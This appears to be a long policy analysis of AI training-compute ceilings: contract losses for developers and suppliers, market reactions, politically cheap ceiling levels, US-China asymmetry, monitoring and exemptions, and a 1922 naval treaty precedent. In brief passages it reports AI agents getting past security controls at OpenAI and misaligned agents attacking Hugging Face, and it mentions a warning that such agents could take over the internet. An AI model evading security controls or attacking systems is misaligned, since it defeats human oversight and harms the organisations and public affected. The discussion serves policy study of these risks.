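Contracts already signed also limit the argument, because Anthropic cannot save money it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. It could save on deals it has yet to make and on looser arrangements, such as the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. According to Tom's Hardware, payments for that capacity depend on how much suppliers make available and on conditions for deploying it. If developers responded to a ceiling by competing harder on data, experiments and inference, they would spend much of the saving on other kinds of computing.

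### Who bears the loss, and in what order

At a site where an AI developer has a take-or-pay contract, the developer bears the first loss because it pays the same rent for capacity that has become less useful to it. The cloud company that owns the chips, the owner of the buildings, and their lenders lose nothing at this stage.

Anthropic's contracts with its largest suppliers require it to make up shortfalls in its spending. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* quotes the draft prospectus on Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Similar terms apply to Amazon.

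In other deals, the supplier could bear the loss sooner. If a ceiling reduced Anthropic's need for chips, Anthropic could use the 90-day exit in its contract with SpaceXAI, which would then have to find another tenant for Colossus 2 in a weak market. Tom's Hardware reports a narrower exit in a $41.3 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda. Either party can end $34.9 billion of that deal if Lambda does not secure the lease for its facility in time.

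A change-of-law clause, which specifies what happens if new legislation makes a contract more expensive or less useful, would alter this order. It may let the parties renegotiate or leave. Neither Reuters nor Tom's Hardware lists one among Anthropic's terms. Without one, the developer would have to rely on general contract law, which usually excuses a party when performance becomes illegal or impossible. Renting chips and paying for them would still be legal under a training ceiling, so the developer would have a weak case for release.

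A treaty that limited the size or speed of clusters would hurt the supplier instead. If Nscale could no longer lawfully deliver a cluster of the agreed size, Anthropic might be able to leave the contract under the missed-delivery clause. Which company bears the loss could therefore depend on whether negotiators limit runs or hardware, even if the political goal is the same.

OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so its contract with Oracle for Abilene cannot be checked in the same way. If OpenAI owes fixed payments for years, it would bear most of the $1.9 billion loss in the mild case. Oracle would bear any of the loss that falls after the contract ends, when it has to rent out aging chips at the market price.

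### If the developer cannot pay

The developer alone bears the loss unless it renegotiates or defaults. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under financing agreements.

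Anthropic has large cash reserves for now. Its $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, plus about $107 billion from its share sale and a private placement, would cover half of the $451.6 billion in commitments due by the end of 2030. Even if other costs used up all its revenue, it could meet its commitments from cash until early 2029, assuming level payments after September 2027. Almost all the remaining commitments, about $449 billion, fall between 2031 and 2045, a period given in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). So suppliers with contracts that run into the 2030s depend much more on Anthropic's growth than those that will collect most of their money by 2028.

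If a developer defaulted, its shareholders would lose first, then its junior lenders. The cloud company would take back the capacity and rent it to others, losing the difference between the old and new rents. As long as it stayed solvent, it would still have to pay for the buildings and repay its own bonds. The site's owner would lose income only after its tenant had failed or left at the end of a lease, and the owner's lenders would lose only after its equity was gone. A guarantee can change this order of losses, as Meta's does at Hyperion.

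The vehicle that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic shows how the layers could divide a loss. Its planned debt was $35.5 billion, including $4.5 billion of junior B notes. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips then sold for only 60 percent of the debt, lenders would be short $14.2 billion, before counting any equity in the vehicle. The B notes would absorb $4.5 billion, and the senior lenders would seek the other $9.7 billion from Broadcom, whose support might not cover all of it.

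A ceiling would weaken several of these protections at once, so the orderly sequence of losses fits the failure of a single tenant better than an industry-wide shock. Lenders rely on selling or re-letting chips if a tenant defaults, but the other possible tenants would be under the same ceiling. Broadcom would face claims on its guarantee while orders for its new chips were falling. Google and Amazon are shareholders in Anthropic as well as its suppliers and resellers. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of lower share prices, weaker debts and missing revenue if AI earns less than expected.

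### What the prospectus tells investors

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares had been warned of many risks. Nearly a third of the company's 335-page IPO filing is risk disclosure, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Besides the mismatch between fixed costs and variable revenue, the risks include fast-changing AI laws that create uncertainty about development and deployment, according to NDTV Profit. Another listed risk is that suppliers could curtail, reprice or terminate the computing capacity Anthropic uses.

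These warnings are poor evidence of what investors expect. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and lawyers have good reason to include remote ones. A warning about regulation also doesn't include the probability of a ceiling of 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. But the disclosures would make it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company had hidden the danger, and they may weaken any claim by owners that a government should compensate them for an unforeseeable rule.

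### How markets have reacted to news of less training

The best-known case of investors fearing weaker demand for AI chips came before any pause. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model, which appeared to match leading American systems at much lower cost. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion in one day. The shares recovered over the following months, and technology companies increased their spending on data centers.

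That episode shows how quickly chip shares can react to doubts about demand for training. But when training gets cheaper because each chip can do more useful work, developers may buy more chips, and they can put the savings toward a larger model. A binding ceiling would block the larger model, so the recovery in Nvidia's shares is weak evidence about whether they would recover after such a law.

Markets first reacted sharply to a proposed slowdown on Monday, 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called on AI companies to slow development. In early trading Nvidia was down 3.2 percent and the main index of chip shares about 6 percent, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment and power suppliers fell further, with Lam Research losing 8 percent and Bloom Energy 8.9 percent, according to The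 Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). SoftBank, which invests in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2 percent.

Shares of the companies that buy chips moved less consistently. Reuters reported Meta and Alphabet up about 2 percent, and Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, interpreted gains at Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet as investors separating companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. That fits the argument that a shared slowdown would spare the largest buyers a round of spending. But The Straits Times reported Meta down more than 1.4 percent in early trading the same day, and both outlets reported Amazon falling. Because the pattern reversed within a morning, it is too weak to settle whether investors expect the largest buyers to benefit from a slowdown.

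Other news was also moving prices. Altman had said that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026, which may explain much of SoftBank's fall. Oil prices were up, and traders expected US interest rates to rise that week. Amodei had not proposed a specific ceiling. One trader told Reuters that the episode was probably "more of a hiccup" for AI shares.

OpenAI's experience later that month suggests that a pause need not deter private investors. By 25 September, the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents got past security controls. On 29 September, Bloomberg reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But investors had not yet paid that valuation, and OpenAI had probably begun preparing such a large sale before the pause. It also intended to resume training once it had better safeguards, so investors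 had no reason to assume a permanent limit.

Credit markets should give a more sober reading, because lenders share little of the upside and care mainly about default. After the September sell-off, Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, told The Straits Times that leases, debts and power commitments would remain if demand growth slowed, which could create credit risk in the AI sector. She was warning about the future, not reporting a jump in borrowing costs. In his October commentary on the prospectus, thezvi wrote that Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt seemed to trade at a yield of about 8.5 percent. A yield on one date cannot show how lenders responded to a pause, and general interest rates were already at multi-year highs.

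### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

On 30 November, when Amodei publicized the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, the shares rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Based on the number of shares implied by the offering, the rise was worth roughly $260 billion, more than eight times the cost of Abilene.

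Little of that can be credited to the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed that Anthropic had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Investors learned only the dates and some further details on 30 November. The essay also announced other safety measures and set out a program for federal legislation, any of which could have influenced buyers.

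The same day, the index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which obliged funds that track the indexes to buy the shares. Traders often buy ahead of such a date. The stock was also recovering from a dip below its $83 offering price the week before. It was up about 8 percent in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, so around half of the day's gain came later. But index buying may not explain the rise, since SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7 percent on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). At most, the price suggests that investors didn't regard the delay as a serious cost.

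They had good reason not to. Postponing a stream of profits by six weeks lowers its present value by only about 1 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, provided rivals do not capture the customers during the delay. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, and Amodei expected its smaller research projects to make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 internal problems, which could reduce the risk that someone steals a valuable model.

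A lasting ceiling would rule out larger training runs and any profits that only they could produce, and a company could not lift it when competitive pressure grew. It would also affect competition and rents differently from one company's decision to delay. A company that delays alone gives its rivals time to catch up but barely changes the supply of chips for other uses. Under a ceiling that applied to everyone, no company would fall behind by complying, but all of them would have spare training capacity to fill at the same time.

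## Which ceiling is politically cheap

Companies fight a rule harder the more it would cost them, and the cost of a training ceiling depends mainly on how much computing a company plans to use in runs above it. Resistance should therefore fall as the ceiling rises, and nearly disappear once the ceiling exceeds every planned run. A politically cheap ceiling, meaning one that powerful companies and governments have too little at stake to fight, lies just above those plans, where it restrains almost nothing.

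This reasoning explains much about the limits companies have endorsed so far, but it assumes that developers act as a bloc and that negotiators can find out the plans.

### Why resistance falls as the ceiling rises

In the mild case for Abilene, the expected direct loss falls from about $1.9 billion under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP to about $0.4 billion at 10^28 and almost nothing at 10^29. Higher ceilings also restrain developers less, since only the 10^27 ceiling would stop runs they are preparing now. For a treaty meant to take effect now, the politically easy ceiling is somewhere around 10^28 FLOP.

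If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.5 times a year, it will grow about twentyfold during two years of negotiation. A ceiling that nobody opposed at the start of the talks could therefore meet strong opposition by the end. Negotiators could avoid this by raising the ceiling as they went, but it would then end up at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

Developers have little reason to oppose a ceiling just above their current plans, but chipmakers may still oppose it because their value depends on clusters that nobody has ordered yet. Nvidia would lose future sales under any ceiling that made much larger training clusters pointless, even one above every current plan. Its shares fell in September after Amodei called for a slowdown without naming a ceiling.

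Developers also compete with each other, and a ceiling that hurts one may suit the rest. Suppose three of them plan runs of 2, 5 and 20 × 10^27 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^28 stops only the third. The other two give up the option of larger runs, but their largest rival can't pull away from them. If those two have enough combined influence, the ceiling that meets the least opposition is below the leader's planned run rather than above everyone's plans. Nobody outside the industry can say whether it is really divided in this way.

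### Owners of threatened assets

Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale developed a theory of such conflicts in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021). They describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming and would lose value under strict policy, such as oil fields and coal plants, and owners of assets that lose value as warming continues, such as coastal property. The contest becomes existential when owners stand to lose everything, and they fight harder as a result. The balance of power can shift because an industry whose assets have lost value has less to spend on politics.

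Applied to AI, the theory predicts that companies with no other business will oppose a low ceiling most fiercely. These include Anthropic and the cloud companies that borrowed money to rent out chips. Microsoft and Alphabet could tolerate a ceiling and might even save money on the next round of construction.

The comparison with climate policy fails in several places. A cluster under a training ceiling can still serve customers, whereas a coal plant that can't burn coal is close to worthless. Chips also age much faster than power stations. If chips last five years, most of those running today will have little value left by 2031. A ceiling that took effect then would mainly threaten equipment that nobody has bought yet, so there are no owners of that equipment to lobby against it now.

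The people whom AI endangers are also harder to organize than the owners of beach houses. If an AI system escaped human control, the victims would include the owners of the clusters, and no one can say in advance whose property would be harmed. Some groups do have specific grievances, such as households whose electricity bills have risen, workers who fear for their jobs and companies that AI agents have hacked. But a ceiling on training would do little for most of them. They want cheaper power, job protection or better security, which politicians can offer without limiting training.

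### How the cheap level rises

Negotiators who set a ceiling just above companies' plans give every company a reason to exaggerate those plans. Suppose a developer intends a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP but tells officials that it is preparing one of 3 × 10^28. If officials set the ceiling at the higher figure, the developer gains sixfold room to grow just by overstating its plans.

Officials would struggle to catch the exaggeration, because the size of a planned run is at least as hard to verify as its start date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the pretraining run it delayed, or will see when the run starts.

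Officials could respond by counting only hardware that companies have already paid for. That would discourage empty announcements, but it would reward companies for building sooner. Climate economists call a similar effect the green paradox, a term associated with Hans-Werner Sinn. Oil owners who expect strict rules later may sell more now, so talk of a future policy can raise emissions before it starts. An AI developer could likewise rush to finish a large training run before a ceiling took effect, especially under a treaty like MIRI's draft, which lets people keep using older models. The owner of a half-built campus could hurry to finish it in the hope of an exemption.

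Waiting costs an oil company little because oil in the ground doesn't become obsolete, but chips do. If Abilene's chips lose their value evenly over five years, buying them a year early uses up about $5 billion of their value. Customers may cover that while demand is strong, but a company that bought chips only to qualify for an exemption under a future treaty would pay heavily for it. If owners expected no exemption, a coming ceiling would lead them to cancel orders instead.

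Developers have shown little sign of using either tactic so far. Meta describes Hyperion as a 5-gigawatt data center, though Epoch AI can find concrete evidence for less than half of that. An inflated plan would look roughly like this, but companies also announce large projects to impress investors, suppliers and local officials, and no government was negotiating a training ceiling at the time. A developer trying to push a ceiling upward would also have to publicize the size of its next run, and none has.

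Spending is no clearer a sign of whether companies expect a training ceiling. Amazon and Alphabet raised their capital budgets over the summer, before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Anthropic postponed its next large run instead of hurrying it. Export controls are a better precedent. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, from Samsung because they expected US restrictions. Buyers of AI hardware therefore do act ahead of a rule they expect, but they currently have little reason to expect a training ceiling.

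### What the White House and the companies prefer

In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. They also supported building more data centers on the same occasion, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (Rozen and Holland, 2026). Amodei says the accord encouraged steps like Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators don't make a cluster less valuable, so cluster owners gave up little by signing.

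In November, according to Gulf News, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad and warned that the country would lose its lead if construction at home slowed. He advised communities to make data centers pay them, adding, "Don't shut them off." These remarks were about data centers, which would keep running under a ceiling on training. But Business Standard reports that he has also opposed broad restrictions on AI development, and a ceiling low enough to constrain training would be such a restriction.

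Developers have asked for limits of their own, but not for a compute ceiling. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, but said that this did not mean halting training. His November essay outlined a law to slow the frontier. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he considered limiting the compute that companies devote to making AI more capable, or forbidding them to train or deploy models above a certain level of capability without adequate safety measures, and he favors the second. Diario TI gives the same account and adds that he proposes no values for the limits, leaving a qualified government agency to set them.

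The cost argument would lead us to expect this preference. A company can get past a capability threshold by improving its safety work, so the option to train a larger model keeps most of its value, whereas a fixed ceiling on FLOP removes that option however careful the company is. As long as the capability threshold has no number, investors also have no specific amount to subtract from their forecasts.

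Amodei could hold the same view for technical reasons, however, since compute is only a proxy for capability. Capability thresholds have a weakness too. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, say that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval could officially authorize risky development.

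Anthropic's lobbying is a better test of its preferences than the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote on X that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an October draft. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. If Bullock is right, Anthropic has used its influence to support a limit that is politically much easier to pass than the one Amodei describes. Amodei has since said that passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities, and support for a strong bill in 2027 would count against Bullock's reading.

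OpenAI prefers to measure models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure and stay below each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. He gave neither an initial limit nor a date, according to Business Standard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, and he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then published a plan for a series of capability tiers. Before moving up a tier, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against the new tier's risks. The plan doesn't cover what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News.

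A perplexity limit could nevertheless reduce training on large clusters more than a compute ceiling would. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given perplexity threefold a year, a developer would reach the limit with a third as much pretraining compute after one year and a ninth after two. Under a fixed compute ceiling, it could keep training with the maximum compute while its models improved. So the wish to protect clusters can't fully explain OpenAI's proposal, unless the company expects the limit to rise or intends to use the chips for something else.

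Reinforcement learning is the obvious use for a developer's clusters once it reaches a perplexity limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's curve for pretraining loss, the quantity behind perplexity. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss depends only on the pretrained model, so it doesn't measure what a model learns afterward from reinforcement learning. A developer at its perplexity limit could therefore fill its clusters with practice tasks and continue to produce more capable systems.

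Independent researchers have proposed a limit that would cost owners more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regulating how companies divide their computing power. In its example, research to make models more capable falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. That moves 46 percent of the company's compute out of such research, a larger shift than the 30 percent in Abilene's mild case. No leading developer is known to have endorsed the proposal.

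### Voters may prefer to limit buildings

Americans have told pollsters for years that they would accept slower AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if it meant companies developed the technology more slowly. But the question was about safety and speed in general terms. It did not mention FLOP, jobs at a local construction site or China, and opponents campaigning against a real ceiling would bring up at least two of those.

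Democrats won sweeping victories in the House, the Senate and governors' races in November 2026, and Business Standard expects renewed efforts to pass AI safety rules. Data centers were a campaign issue because of their effects on electricity rates, air and water. But voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats, and a vote against a new substation is little evidence of what they think about training runs. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass a law over Trump's veto, and a treaty would need a president willing to negotiate it.

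In September, before the election, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most radical bill so far, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Such a pause would cost data center owners more than a ceiling of 10^28, and possibly more than one of 10^27.

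Voters may accept a limit on building data centers more readily than one on training. They can see a data center and know how it affects their bills, and a county can refuse a permit without an agreement with China. Training runs are invisible to voters, and their dangers are disputed. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports Amodei's view that opposition to data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, voters might accept help with jobs and electricity in place of either limit.

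Owners, by contrast, would lose more from a ban on construction than from a training ceiling. A ceiling would leave most of a campus's income intact, while a ban would wipe out the whole value of an unbuilt campus, including the inference it would have sold. But companies with finished sites would gain from a ban if demand kept growing, because rents at Abilene and Colossus 2 would rise. Some owners who would oppose a ceiling could therefore support a construction limit.

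It would be a poor substitute for one, because developers could still do every training run that 2026 hardware allows, including runs above 10^27 FLOP at Abilene.

### A ceiling that binds Americans first

Chinese companies would lose much less under the same ceiling because their known clusters are smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026 and will have 141,000 in early 2028. The table compares this site with Abilene, using 8-bit arithmetic and 30 percent utilization for every site. It also includes Galaxy, a campus the energy company Envision is building in the same region. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports a planned capacity of up to 800 megawatts by the end of 2027, for two unnamed internet companies. Galaxy's chips are unknown, so its figures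 assume the same computing power per megawatt as Horinger has today.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, Nov 2026 | 81,000 | 241 days | 6.6 years |
| Horinger, early 2028 | 141,000 | 138 days | 3.8 years |
| Galaxy, end of 2027 (assumed chips) | 381,000 | 51 days | 1.4 years |
| Abilene, Nov 2026 | 1,019,000 | 19 days | 191 days |

A ceiling of 10^27 would stop training runs at Abilene that are too large for Horinger to finish in 100 days. Galaxy could exceed that ceiling if the campus opens on schedule with chips like Huawei's, so it might constrain Chinese plans within about a year. A ceiling of 10^28 wouldn't affect either Chinese site for years. Either ceiling could constrain Chinese plans sooner if sites are linked or if the database is missing large ones.

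Chips are the main reason for the difference. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per watt as Chinese chips, so a Chinese site would deliver 40 percent of the computing power of an American one using the same electricity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Nvidia will produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and roughly 100 times as much in 2028.

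Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, but this is becoming harder. In November, according to Gulf News, the United States began requiring data centers anywhere in the world to get a license before supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China.

So a ceiling of 10^27 looks favorable to China. American companies would stop growing their runs, and a Chinese developer could match the largest legal run by using Horinger for eight months. American politicians who worry about China have reason to prefer 10^28, which would preserve a large American advantage for longer. The politics of investment also favor the higher ceiling.

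The fear that limits would hand China the lead may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Each further gain in capability also takes a multiple of the previous compute, so American companies that gave up a large share of their compute would lose proportionally less ground. The article concludes that compute limits would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, and that the United States could regulate without waiting for China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the lead is large enough to make the China objection manageable.

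Beijing has shown no eagerness to accept the bargain. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, cites the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers. Amodei had combined the slowdown with export controls, so the response doesn't show how China would judge a shared ceiling without those controls. Chinese officials might still dislike a rule that froze their companies below the American level, even if it blocked nothing those companies could do that year.

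A limit on building data centers would be even more lopsided. Nearly 90 data centers are planned for the Chinese city of Ulanqab, and Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, relaying a CNN report, found no public opposition to such projects in China. American voters might force their government to limit construction, but China would face no equivalent pressure to do the same.

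### MIRI's case for starting from the danger

MIRI rejects choosing a ceiling by its cost to owners. Its researchers want the world to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk, so they would base the ceiling on the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. Nobody knows that amount. Scaling laws can forecast a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its training compute, but someone still has to work out which loss corresponds to a dangerous ability. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving.

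MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Its researchers admit that even a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble on what today's algorithms can do, and that a ceiling set too low would waste a great deal of value. They don't give political resistance as a reason for choosing a level.

Suppose an adviser thinks the dangerous amount of training compute is equally likely to be anywhere from 10^25 to 10^30 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. A ceiling of 10^28 then has a 40 percent chance of being below that amount, a ceiling of 10^27 has a 60 percent chance, and a ceiling of 10^24 is certain to be below it. If better algorithms reduce the dangerous amount threefold a year, the chances for the two higher ceilings fall to 21 and 41 percent within two years. MIRI's draft would restrict research on algorithms to try to prevent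 this decline, and the proposals for higher ceilings would need similar restrictions for their protection to last.

The adviser should also consider how likely governments are to adopt each ceiling. If they had a 30 percent chance of agreeing on 10^28, the chance of getting a ceiling that was both adopted and low enough would be 12 percent at first and about 6 percent two years later. MIRI's ceiling would do equally well with a 12 percent chance of adoption, or 6 percent on the later figures. Whether its chance is that high depends largely on events, since an AI disaster could make a ceiling that now seems impossible look moderate.

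Recent warnings also weaken the case for a ceiling above companies' plans. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misaligned agents like the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. The models he was warning about would probably take no more than a few times 10^27 FLOP to train. If he is right, a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP is too high to prevent the danger that he thinks justifies slowing down.

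### What a high ceiling could prepare

A ceiling that is politically easy to adopt might still be worth having if it led governments to set up monitoring and gave them a rule they could tighten later. Higher ceilings are easier to monitor. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24. To police a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on clusters, including linked ones, with more than about half a million H100-equivalents, since exceeding the ceiling in a year of 8-bit training would take about that many.

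Even a limit that blocked no training runs would give governments information they now lack. Companies would have to report the size of each large run, so governments would know whether any model has already passed 10^27 FLOP. Officials could also recognize exaggerated plans more easily by comparing them with a company's record.

In the record-keeping system Dean and Larsen describe, each company would log the GPU-hours used by every job, along with details such as the type of work, and auditors would check the log. They don't think the basic version would withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that meant a company could hide 6 percent of Abilene's computing, it could secretly use about 1.1 × 10^27 8-bit FLOP a year. Audits that accurate could enforce a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP at the campus but might miss a run just over 10^27.

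The methods would be less useful for a much lower ceiling. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 19,500 H100-equivalents, which fit in an ordinary data center building. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period takes about 195. At that level, inspectors trained on a few gigawatt campuses would have to find and watch thousands of small clusters, and MIRI concedes that its own limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites probably can't be monitored reliably. A high ceiling is therefore a plausible first step toward a ceiling of 10^27 or 10^26 FLOP, but a much weaker one toward the level MIRI wants.

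The ceiling would also become harder to lower the longer governments waited. While it restricts nobody, data center owners can keep buying equipment whose value depends on the ceiling staying where it is. If lowering it required every government's consent, one government with large clusters could block the change. The treaty could instead lower the ceiling automatically unless members voted to stop. To offset a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, the ceiling would have to fall from 10^28 to 10^27 in about two years.

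A high ceiling meets little opposition from data center owners partly because they believe it will stay high. If Abilene's backers thought there was an even chance that a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP would drop to 10^27 while their chips were new, they would count about half of the resulting $1.9 billion loss from the start and begin lobbying against the ceiling before the first vote.

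## Ways to fit a ceiling to clusters already paid for

A government that wants a ceiling low enough to restrain training can reduce current owners' losses by exempting existing equipment, raising or lowering the ceiling in stages, reserving most of the chips for serving customers, or paying the owners. Each method shifts the cost to someone else or weakens the limit, and some do both.

### Exempting sites and runs

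If a treaty set a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP but exempted every data center already running, OpenAI could still use all of Abilene for single runs of up to 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit training, or 1.9 × 10^28 in a year. The site's backers would lose nothing and might even gain, because Abilene would become one of the few places where anyone could legally train a model that large. Developers without access to an exempt site would be at a disadvantage, and the public would still face much of the risk that the ceiling was meant to reduce.

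An exemption for sites under construction would undermine higher ceilings too. If Epoch AI's projections hold, the finished Fairwater campus in Wisconsin could pass 10^28 FLOP in 43 days of 8-bit training.

The effect of an exemption depends on whether it covers the campus or the chips. The owner of an exempt campus could replace its chips with faster ones, and the largest legal training run would grow each time. An exemption tied to individual chips by serial number would shrink as the chips failed or became too slow to be worth the electricity they use. At Abilene, such an exemption would have little value by about 2031. The treaty would also have to forbid owners from linking exempt chips at several sites into one cluster.

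A narrower concession is to exempt training runs that have already begun, so that developers don't have to throw away half-trained models. But a developer could start several runs with little compute and use the exemption to finish them years later. A treaty could prevent this by exempting only runs that developers had registered by a cutoff date, each up to a declared compute total. The date should already have passed when governments announce it, because companies that expect a rule have reason to build and train early.

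### Battleships in 1922

The United States proposed a cutoff of this kind for warships. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised delegates with a detailed plan at the opening of a naval conference in Washington on 12 November 1921, according to a cable report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The full text is in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*. The plan let countries finish cruisers, destroyers and aircraft carriers only if they had laid the keels by 11 November, the day before Hughes spoke, so that no country could qualify more ships by rushing to start them after hearing the plan.

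Hughes offered no such exemption for capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that then decided naval strength. The United States was building 15 of them, had spent more than $330 million on them, and had completed over 80 percent of the work on some. He proposed scrapping all 15. He argued that if the United States finished them, rivals would build ships to match and the race would continue.

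The treaty that five powers signed in February 1922 was less strict, largely because of one Japanese battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as launched but unfinished. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it, according to Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*. Admiral Kato, Japan's delegate, pleaded for the ship because public feeling at home was strong. Britain agreed on condition that the fleet ratio stayed the same and that Japan scrapped older tonnage, according to another cable in Papers Past.

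Keeping the ratio meant giving the other two navies new ships as well. According to the official statement reprinted in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, the United States would complete two battleships and scrap two older ones, while Britain would build two and scrap four. An exemption for one ship of 33,800 tons had therefore led to four more modern battleships, including two British ones that did not exist yet. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, welcomed the British ships partly because building them would prevent unemployment in the shipyards.

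Even a nearly finished ship could be scrapped. The December statement said the *Washington* was about 90 percent complete and named it as one of the two ships the United States would keep. But the final text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), lists it for scrapping. Of the 15 ships in Hughes's offer, the United States finished two as battleships, converted two into aircraft carriers and gave up the other eleven.

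The carriers were the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. The treaty let each country save money by converting up to two condemned capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the normal carrier limit of 27,000. It barred any other conversion of a condemned ship into a warship. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, note that the navies had used most of their battleship allowance and very little of their carrier allowance. This encouraged them to build carriers, which later dominated naval warfare.

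If governments restrict large training runs but not inference, developers will look for ways to make progress through inference. Hughes faced a similar problem with naval aircraft and proposed no limit on them, because navies could easily adapt commercial planes.

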